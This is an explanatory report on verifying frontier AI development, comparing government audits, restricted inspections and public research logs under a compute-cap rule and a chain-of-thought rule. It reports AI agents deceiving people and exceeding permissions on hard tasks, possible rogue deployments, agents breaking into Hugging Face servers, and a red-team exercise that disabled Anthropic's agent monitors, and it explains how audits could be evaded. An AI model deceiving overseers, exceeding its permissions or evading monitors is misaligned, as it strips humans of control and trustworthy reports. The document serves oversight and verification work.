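# Government audits, restricted inspections and real-time public logs as ways to verify frontier AI development

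## What there is to verify and three ways of checking it

Verifying frontier AI development means gathering evidence that lets one party judge whether another is following a rule about how it builds AI, without having to trust it. The party being checked is a frontier AI developer, a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. The party that wants the evidence may be the developer's own government, a foreign government that has signed an agreement, or a rival company that will hold back only if its competitors do too.

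There are three main ways to get that evidence. Officials can audit the developer at set intervals. Outsiders can inspect it under restrictions, seeing only part of the evidence and disclosing even less. Or the developer can publish a log of its research as the work happens. Which works best depends on the rule being checked and on what goes on inside a developer.

### How a frontier model comes about

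An AI model is a very long list of numbers called model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training produces the weights. A program gives the model text or tasks, scores its output, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training requires data, algorithms (the code that turns data into a model) and compute (the processing power of specialised chips in data centres). *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, divides a model's life into training, which creates it; fine-tuning, which shapes its behaviour; and inference, which uses it to do work.

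The training run behind a named product comes at the end of a much longer process, in which developers run experiments at various scales, generate artificial data, test which ideas deserve a big run, and train models that they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. The share was about 12% for Z.ai and 23% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers. These figures are rough and cover only three companies, but they all suggest that a rule covering only final training runs would miss most of the spending.

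The company may then use the finished model internally, to write code or help with the next round of experiments, before any customer has used it. Release comes last and is normally the only step the public sees.

### Why outsiders cannot simply look

A data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, notes in its *Summary* (2026) of ways to verify AI agreements that most chips used to run AI can also train it. A developer's assurance that its chips only serve customers therefore needs checking. Satellite pictures reveal the rough size of a data centre, and other sources may give an idea of the hardware inside, but Harack and colleagues point out that neither reveals what the chips are computing. Most details of AI development are, in their phrase, "invisible by default". Spies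 may find out more, but a state that publishes their findings risks exposing how it got them.

The developer therefore has to cooperate, but evidence that proves compliance usually also reveals secrets, such as military work or algorithms that competitors want. Harack and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification system partly because effective checks would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

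Compliance with a prohibition is also far harder to prove than a capability, which a developer can simply demonstrate. The evidence has to cover everything the organisation does to show that no team is working on a banned technique. Verifiers usually begin by asking the developer to declare its sites, chips and projects. They then check the list and search separately for omissions. Because chips are finite, the more of the known stock the declared work accounts for, the less is left for a covert project, meaning AI development on undeclared hardware or at undeclared sites.

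Harack and colleagues concluded that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. They assumed hard conditions, including states that cheat whenever they expect to get away with it. A government checking a company subject to its laws has an easier task, because it can demand records and punish false statements.

### Plan A and the argument over publication

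The case for publishing research as it happens comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, released in July 2026. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to slow AI down, so that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Much of the plan deals with the two countries' distrust of each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes them taking joint control of the supply of new chips, tracking down the existing ones, and moving them into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors may inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the search would find 98.5% of existing chips. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

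The group also proposes what it calls total research transparency, under which developers would publish nearly all frontier AI research but not the model weights. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the scenario's six authors, said that outside groups could then "check the AI company's homework". Customers' conversations with AI would stay private.

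A supplement to the scenario compares this proposal with more guarded ones. The main alternative is filtered transparency, in which auditors inside a secured site see the research and only approved reports leave. The group accepts that full publication would leak more algorithms and so help covert projects. It still prefers publication because it worries more that governments will regulate AI badly on the advice of the few experts who can see the evidence. Someone more worried about covert projects would have good reason to choose filtered transparency.

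Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, welcomed the proposal in a reply. She argued that full publication would make it much simpler to work out what the rules should be and to enforce them. But she expects the world to end up with a more limited system of third-party audits, and METR's own assessments are early versions of that. Kokotajlo is not optimistic either. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview recorded in late July 2026, he guessed that total research transparency was probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

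A legislature that regulated AI developers without a deal with China would still have to decide whether they must open their records to officials, to selected outsiders or to everyone. In the same interview, Kokotajlo said that it might have been better to recommend that the United States regulate its own developers first and talk to China afterwards.

### Three methods, three choices in each

In a periodic government audit, officials or auditors they appoint examine AI development at set intervals and report their findings. In a restricted inspection, outsiders get access to only some records, sites or staff and face limits on what they may disclose. A real-time public log is a record of research activity that anyone can read as the work happens.

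Each definition settles three separate matters at once.

| Method | How often someone looks | How deep the access goes | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic government audit | At set intervals, such as once a year | As deep as the auditors' legal powers allow | The government, and the public if officials publish the report |
| Restricted inspection | By arrangement, from a single visit to a permanent presence | Some records, sites or staff | The inspectors, and others only as far as the terms allow |
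| Real-time public log | Continuously | Nearly all research records, without the model weights | Anyone |

Other combinations are possible. Under filtered transparency, auditors could watch the research every day, as readers of a public log would, while the public saw only edited reports. A government could also audit once a year and then publish all its findings online. Kokotajlo described another possibility to 80,000 Hours, in which one country's auditors would bring a device running their own AI into the other country's data centre. The AI would read through all the activity there and report only whether anyone had broken the rules, and the auditors would then destroy the device. This would allow very deep access while disclosing almost nothing, but the technology does not exist yet.

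Suppose a public log exposes a violation within a week and a yearly audit takes ten months to find it. The difference could come entirely from how often someone looked, since a government office receiving the same records privately, as they came in, might have noticed just as soon. Publicity may have advantages of its own: many more people read the records, some of them work for competitors and know what to look for, and the developer cannot predict what analyses they will run. Measuring those advantages requires comparing the public log with a private feed of the same records, because a comparison with a yearly audit would also include the effect of more frequent checking.

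### Two sample rules

**Rule 1: at most 20% of a developer's compute may go to research and training.** Kokotajlo suggested this limit to 80,000 Hours, with the other 80% going to serving customers. He put the current share for research and training at "maybe half", and guessed that the rule would slow AI progress by something like 25% or 50%. He also thought it would be fairly easy to enforce, because a government would need only a rough picture of what the data centres were doing. He described these ideas as tentative.

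The cap would restrict at least one leading developer more than he supposed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* analyzes the accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers, and an estimated 66% or more went to training, research and internal use. If spending is used as a measure of compute, Rule 1 would have allowed about $1.8 billion for research, while training, research and internal use together came to at least $5.9 billion.

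The rule needs careful drafting for that category because it has to say which internal uses count as research. When Anthropic's own model helps an accountant, the compute is hardly research, but when the same model writes training code, it probably is. The rule also has to set the period over which the share is averaged, since a developer could be well over 20% one month and well under it the next. Anthropic describes its compute as a single resource shared across all workloads, so there is no separate research building with its own electricity meter. Some of a developer's compute may also be in another company's data centre. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

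Even so, this kind of rule is comparatively easy to check. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the amount of compute, and its division between training and inference, among the things that verifiers can check now or will soon be able to check. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* (2026) cautions that such ratios reveal little about whether anyone is developing AI covertly. These positions are compatible, because a developer could comply with Rule 1 on every declared chip while training a model on undeclared chips.

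**Rule 2: no training that rewards or penalises a model's chain of thought.** The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers. People can read it to check on the model, and it sometimes reveals a plan to cheat on a task that the final answer would have hidden. This check works only while the text reflects how the model actually reaches its answer. Much of today's training uses a grading program to score the model's attempts, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions cheating, the model may stop cheating, or it may keep cheating without mentioning it, and people reading the chain of thought would no longer be warned.

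A violation can be as small as a mistake in the few lines of code that determine whether the grader reads the whole transcript or only the final answer. Many developers have said they intend to avoid putting much training pressure on the chain of thought, and more than one has reported applying such pressure by accident.

Checking the two rules requires different evidence. With reliable meters and an agreed definition of research, someone could check Rule 1 without learning how the developer's models work. Rule 2 is about what code does, and a run that breaks it can use the same chips for the same number of hours as a run that complies. Anyone checking Rule 2 therefore needs to see the training code and have some assurance that this is the code that ran.

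### Four tests

Four tests apply to each method under each rule. The first is detection delay, the time from the start of a violation to the moment someone outside the developer recognises it. The second is coverage, the share of the relevant activity that the method reveals across declared and undeclared sites. The third is resistance to deception, or how hard it would be for the developer to mislead the people checking by giving them false, selective or staged evidence. The last is whether the timing of the checks gives a developer a reason to rush work through before the next one.

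## How a periodic government audit is carried out

An audit begins with a legal mandate and may end with a sanction. In between, the auditors decide what to examine and what standard to apply, ask for documents, interview staff, run tests, draft findings, hear the developer's reply and write a report. Neither the European Union nor the United States yet requires frontier AI developers to go through all these steps on a fixed schedule. But the EU already has most of the necessary powers, and Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028.

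### The legal mandate

Officials can examine a developer either because a law lets them or because the developer agrees. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, which both test frontier models, depend on agreement. They can test a model that a developer offers them, but they cannot demand the training code or question the developer's staff. Such agreements need no legislation, and a developer may speak more freely to officials who cannot fine it. However, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of the assessments they allow. A developer that was breaking a rule could decline to be assessed. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, American policy under President Trump has relied mainly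 on voluntary pledges and executive orders, and as of October 2026 Congress had not passed a federal AI law.

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, can act without the developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's (2026) summary of the EU's AI Act. These evaluations are not held on a fixed schedule. The European Commission's *Article 92* page gives two grounds for an evaluation: the developer's documents were not enough to judge whether it complied, or the office wants to investigate a large-scale risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

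It is also unclear how much of a model's development the Act covers. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, argue that current rules do not cover research, testing or development, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The Commission rejects this. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they take effect if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Even on that reading, the Act may not cover a model that stays inside the company and causes no incident, and rules on development mostly concern such models.

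Illinois comes closer to a periodic audit. In July 2026 its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large frontier developers will have to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the Act and assess their internal controls. The duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. It starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The law firm Latham & Watkins finds no equivalent in California or New York.

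Illinois requires audits on a schedule but does not perform them; the developer chooses the auditor. According to another law firm, Clark Hill, the developer must then publish a high-level summary and a redacted report and submit both to the state. State officials would need some other power to read the redacted passages. The EU sets no schedule, but the Commission itself acts as the auditor and appoints any outside experts, who work on its behalf.

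### Scope and standard

Auditing one model is quicker and cheaper than auditing a whole company, but a correct result can still mislead. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A developer has many models at any time, including unreleased research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Auditors who examine only the flagship model may find it well controlled and miss a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the company's models, its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. A rule about development also covers models that are never released, so checking compliance requires this breadth.

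The standard can be a precise limit, such as a 20% cap, or a broader judgement about how well the company manages itself. Illinois chose the latter. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says auditors will evaluate "substantial compliance" with the Act and assess internal controls. A broader judgement lets auditors forgive a small mistake and criticise a problem that the drafters did not foresee. With a precise limit, two auditors who have the same evidence should reach the same answer. Neither sample rule is in the Illinois Act, so a developer could probably break both and still pass, unless it had promised to follow them in its own safety framework.

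Brundage and colleagues would have auditors write down their questions, measurements and pass marks before seeing any results, so that they cannot change these afterwards. The auditors should still be free to widen the scope if they find a reason to. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture. A new training run or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor whatever changes from day to day.

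### Documents, interviews and tests

Auditors usually start with documents, which take little effort to read and help them decide whom to interview and what to test. An EU request must state its legal basis and purpose, identify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. Some covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

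A developer can answer every question auditors ask and still omit important information. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw their own random samples from the logs, compare internal documents with public ones, and give employees a protected way to report omissions. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditors should assume the worst about what it withholds. Financial auditors have similar rules.

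Interviews help auditors find out whether staff follow the written procedures. An auditor might ask an engineer to name the person who approved a particular training run, then look for the approval in the records.

In the tests, auditors can repeat a sample of the developer's own evaluations to see whether they get the same results, or try to provoke behaviour that the developer says it has prevented. For this testing, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows officials to request a model's weights, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the full access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, because a developer that could see the tests could train its model to pass them.

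The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Testing on government premises makes it easier to keep the test questions secret, but it may require a second copy of the model's weights that must be protected from theft. Testing at the developer's site avoids the extra copy but leaves the developer in control of the machines.

A legal right to test a model does not guarantee prompt access. The New Indian Express reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States imposed export controls, and an EU official said this could happen again.

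### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an audit proves depends on the evidence auditors get and how much they take on trust. Brundage and colleagues distinguish four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They had mainly private auditors in mind, but the levels describe evidence and methods, so government auditors can use them too.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What auditors can establish | What may escape them |
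|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with its chain of thought; a few internal documents; the company's written statements | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training logs; compute allocation records; safety documents; interviews across departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
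| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; detailed compute accounts; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs everywhere; checks on the chips themselves; unannounced inspections; several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

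The biggest step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. At AAL-2, auditors still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they sampled are typical of the rest. A government that suspects a developer of cheating would learn little from such an audit. Even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes are very high, so AAL-4 is intended for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China. On paper, the AI Office can already request the depth of model access that AAL-3 requires, but for an evaluation rather than for years of monitoring.

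In January 2026 the authors judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-4 would require hardware-based proof of what the chips had been running (hardware attestation), and logs in which any later change leaves a trace. Engineers would need to write the software for this, prove mathematically that it works correctly, and install it throughout the developer's infrastructure. Auditors would also destroy a sample of chips to look for tampering. Much of this technology is still immature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried a related method, which runs a test inside a sealed-off part of a chip to protect both sides' secrets, but only on small systems outside production. Several independent teams would also need full access to the organisation, which no developer is used to giving. The authors thought that AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if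 significant investment began soon.

An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit several million dollars a year, though these estimates are very uncertain. Leading developers spend billions on compute and could easily afford any of these audits. Technology, expert staff and access are scarcer than money.

### Findings, reply and report

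Before auditors finalise a finding, the developer should have a chance to respond. When the European Commission considers a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to comment in writing on the preliminary findings. The developer can also ask to see the evidence in the Commission's file, although some of it may be shown only to outside lawyers and experts who have promised to keep it secret. A right of reply helps auditors catch their own errors and makes a sanction easier to defend in court, but it also delays the outcome and lets the developer bargain over wording. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors and add evidence at set points, and record its objections along with the auditors' answers.

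The final report should give the scope, the level of assurance, the conclusions, the reasoning and any recommended fixes. It should also list what the auditors did not examine and why, since a clean result means little if the developer refused access to half the company. Publishing the full report would let outside experts check the auditors' work, but it could also reveal trade secrets or an unfixed security hole. One proposal is to send the complete report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and to give the public a summary with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair.

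### What officials can do with a bad finding

The AI Office can order a developer to comply or to reduce a risk and, in the most extreme case, can restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, this would exceed €9 billion. A developer can also offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter. This may fix the problem without years of litigation, but Christoph warns that if the office accepts vague assurances, developers will conclude that it is unwilling to confront them. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market based on a provisional finding, before it opens formal proceedings.

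Illinois has much weaker sanctions. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce SB 315, and Latham & Watkins puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the embarrassment of a bad public report may matter more.

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine AI companies. The companies could pay the evaluators, but the fee could not depend on the result. According to CNA, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its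 developer's controls. People in Washington disagree over whether officials should be able to stop a model without a judge's approval.

Commerce officials who found such a risk would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could step in, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*. The leaked bill would also override state rules on third-party audits, presumably including those in Illinois.

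There is a reasonable case for involving a judge, because suspending a model can disrupt many customers' work and officials may act on weak evidence or for political reasons. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Anthropic's draft bill would probably prevent officials from forcing another such halt without a court order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" in The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. But he considers it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill that would let the government halt dangerous deployments.

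The high threshold is a bigger problem for verification than the judge. Auditors might prove that a developer spent 35% of its compute on research, breaking Rule 1, or trained a model to hide its reasoning, breaking Rule 2. But officials could hardly show that 50 people were about to die as a result, so they would have no grounds to block the model. Legislators who want developers to keep such rules need penalties for breaking the rule itself, such as fines or a temporary cut in permitted compute. Courts could still review those penalties.

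### Public or private auditors

Government auditors can use legal powers to open a developer's records and can hold the security clearances needed to examine military work. They also do not depend on the developer for future contracts, as a private firm may. Brundage and colleagues mostly favour private auditors but accept that the government would probably have to take part at AAL-4. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could be hired as auditors, so they have an interest in who does the audits.

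They object to relying entirely on governments mainly because officials may lack expertise, capacity and speed. Few people understand frontier training well enough to audit it, and AI companies can outbid a government for them. The AI Office has about 125 staff for all its duties, according to The New Indian Express, and Benifei thinks this is nowhere near enough. Christoph cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just for supervising general-purpose models.

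Private firms must recruit from the same small pool of experts, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. They also propose a non-profit body to license and inspect private auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal. Such a body could pay more than the government does and still be backed by public authority.

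The EU's solution is to appoint private experts to work under official powers. When choosing them, the European Commission must consider any shared ownership or staff and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This seems better than the Illinois arrangement for checking a developer that may be cheating, because the state brings in the expertise it lacks while keeping its legal powers, and the developer does not choose its own auditor.

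### Auditing the 20% compute cap

Suppose officials audit a developer's compliance with Rule 1 over a 90-day period. The developer owns or rents 100,000 chips, which gives it 216 million chip-hours. If the law measures the cap against this total, research and training may use at most 43.2 million.

The auditors first check the total against purchase records, electricity bills and rental contracts. They need the power to question the companies that rent out chips as well as the developer. Then they examine the logs, which show 41 million chip-hours for research and training, 160 million for serving customers and 10 million of idle time. The remaining 5 million are unrecorded. If all of those went to research and training, the developer used 46 million chip-hours for that purpose, or 21.3% of the total. The auditors cannot confirm compliance until the developer shows that at least 2.8 million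 of the unrecorded chip-hours went to something else.

Auditors also check the labels by taking a random sample of jobs marked as customer service and finding out what each one did. If 2% of the chip-hours in that category were used for research, that would add 3.2 million chip-hours and put the developer over the cap, even if every missing hour had an innocent explanation. Most of this work is accounting, and the evidence is roughly what auditors get at AAL-2. The audit should expose careless labelling, but a developer that forged its logs or left some chips out of its records might pass.

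### Auditing the chain-of-thought rule

For Rule 2, the auditors ask for a list of all training runs that used a grading program, along with the code and settings for each. They choose which runs to examine and check whether the grader received the whole transcript or only the final answer. They can also test the grader by giving it two transcripts with the same answer, only one of which mentions cheating in the reasoning. If the scores consistently differ, the grader is reading the chain of thought. To check that the developer actually used this code, the auditors can rerun a short stretch of training and compare the results with the original logs.

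Sampling is riskier here than under Rule 1, because there may be only a few bad runs to find. If a developer carried out 500 runs and five broke the rule, auditors who examined 50 at random would have a 41% chance of picking at least one bad run. They would need to examine 184 for a 90% chance. If the developer kept the settings of all 500 runs in a standard format, software could search them and the auditors could investigate anything unusual.

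Developers have broken this rule by accident, so the law should distinguish between mistakes that developers report and mistakes that they hide. If both lead to the same fine, engineers have less reason to report a mistake. Deliberate violations are harder to find, since the developer can leave the run off the list. The auditors would then have to account for all of the developer's compute, and a short fine-tuning run might still be too small to notice.

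## How inspectors with restricted access work

Inspectors with restricted access see only what the developer, or an agreement between governments, allows, and they may have to keep some of it confidential. Unlike government auditors with legal powers, they can't insist on seeing a record. Much of the outside checking of frontier developers so far has worked this way, and the nonprofit METR has done a large part of it.

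### What the terms can limit

A full inspection of a developer would be very intrusive. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspectors interviewing staff, auditing documents and training transcripts, and possibly reviewing code. It warns that nations may object on privacy and sovereignty grounds. Negotiators can make an inspection more acceptable by limiting any of seven things.

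| Limit on | Typical terms | What the limit protects |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | One office or data centre, with an escort | Unrelated projects, military work, the machines that hold the weights |
| Records | Selected documents, or copies without the sensitive passages | Algorithms, training data, customers' information |
| Staff | Interviews with named contacts only | Secrets that an employee might mention in passing |
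| Model access | Questions to the model, but no view of its weights | The weights and the model's design |
| Questions | A stated link between each question and the rule or risk | Trade secrets that have nothing to do with the inspection |
| Time | A few weeks | Staff time, and methods that inspectors could learn during a long stay |
| Disclosure | The developer's right to remove passages before publication | Anything that rivals or attackers could use |

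A pilot at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 combined several of these limits. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information.

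Such precautions make sense even for a developer that follows every rule, because inspectors who hold secrets become targets for attackers. METR (2026) reported two attacks on its systems that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

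The limits can also exclude the evidence needed to check compliance with a rule. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material that the company cannot publish. Both sample rules depend on such material, so inspectors can verify compliance only if they can see the material privately and publish at least their conclusion.

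### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, describes a restricted inspection in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to some non-public information, including how they used AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) internally. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

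According to Cotra, who ran the process, METR sent the companies a questionnaire in which every question needed a clear connection to the risk under study, so its staff had to plan their argument before they had seen the evidence. METR's contacts at each company passed the answers up the chain of command, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them, so METR received a very official response.

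The companies could also redact anything they had shared. Until they finished redacting, which took months, only a tiny group within METR could see and discuss all the evidence. A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owner which doors might be unlocked, without having the blueprints.

METR also gathered its own evidence. It used six benchmarks, including four of its own, and gave the agents eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. It collected incidents of misbehaviour from public documents, private company reports and its own tests.

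METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task, or to appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

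METR's conclusions about what agents can do are better supported than those that depend on how the models were trained, because it could test the models itself but relied more heavily on the companies' word about training. METR judged that reading the chain of thought was likely to reveal misbehaviour, partly because the companies said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. That statement is close to a declaration of compliance with Rule 2, but a developer that had accidentally trained on the chain of thought could truthfully have made it too.

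### Why inspectors miss problems that nobody has foreseen

Developers can reasonably ask inspectors to explain the purpose of each question. Otherwise, an inspector could ask about any profitable technique, and the developer would struggle to tell a safety concern from industrial espionage. But the connection between a question and a danger can be obvious only after someone has thought of the danger.

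METR could ask about "neuralese", for example, because researchers already worried about it. A model that reasons in neuralese uses strings of numbers instead of words, so people cannot read its chain of thought. All four companies said they did not use such designs. METR could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, although the answer might have revealed something unexpected and led to further questions.

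Suppose a developer lets an older model choose the examples used to train a new one, and those choices gradually teach the new model to conceal its mistakes. Inspectors would learn about this arrangement from a full description of the training process, but if they could only ask a list of specific questions, they would find it only if they had already guessed that it might exist.

Confidentiality during the analysis adds to the problem because fewer people can notice anything odd. Cotra recalls that new considerations and ways of framing the evidence emerged once METR could talk to a wider range of experts. By then, the inspectors had already chosen their questions and received the answers.

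In a later essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued that developers' safety claims are still too vague to verify cleanly. She would rather have outside investigators form hypotheses about the risks and look for new evidence, as scientists do. Her objection is weaker where lawmakers have already written a precise rule. An inspector checking a 20% cap knows what to ask, so narrow questions do less harm than in an investigation meant to discover which rules developers need.

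### Working inside a developer

Inspectors who can test a developer's systems themselves can find flaws that the developer does not know about. As part of the Frontier Risk Report, one METR employee spent three weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems. He posed as a misbehaving AI agent and tried to defeat the software that monitors Anthropic's agents for severe misconduct.

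He disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that he would have been caught almost immediately if his notes and brainstorming had also been monitored. A real agent would have to do much of that planning in its chain of thought, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable the monitors. This conclusion depends on developers keeping the chain of thought informative, which Rule 2 is meant to ensure.

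During those three weeks, the employee could not tell even his manager how the exercise was going. Cotra remembers him keeping a poker face in their regular meetings. The restriction protected Anthropic's secrets, but it also kept his colleagues at METR from suggesting other lines of attack or questioning his interpretation.

The OpenAI pilot also found flaws that a questionnaire would probably have missed. CNA reports that the two researchers found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. A short visit can prove that such flaws exist, but it gives only weak evidence that there are no others. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding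 it while they worked.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Inspectors also depend on what staff feel free to tell them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said publicly that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, for a "breach of trust", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research's investigation into how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

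OpenAI says the three fired employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company adds that they did so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and says it agrees with the recommendations the three made in a letter after they left.

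Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traces the dismissals to a leak inquiry. On 1 September, a news site published a story about the design of OpenAI's latest model. OpenAI's security staff later asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood, had helped METR analyse the Hugging Face logs, and the investigators suspected him of the leak. He denies leaking confidential information. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

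All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never explained in writing what they had mishandled. Korbak says he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email, access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier. OpenAI says the access itself was not the problem.

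The public evidence does not show which account is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders, and he wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules could list approved channels, specify who decides whether an employee can share a document, and protect anyone who answers questions through those channels.

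Anthropic has partly done this. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks. Hindustan Times notes that model architectures are among the exceptions.

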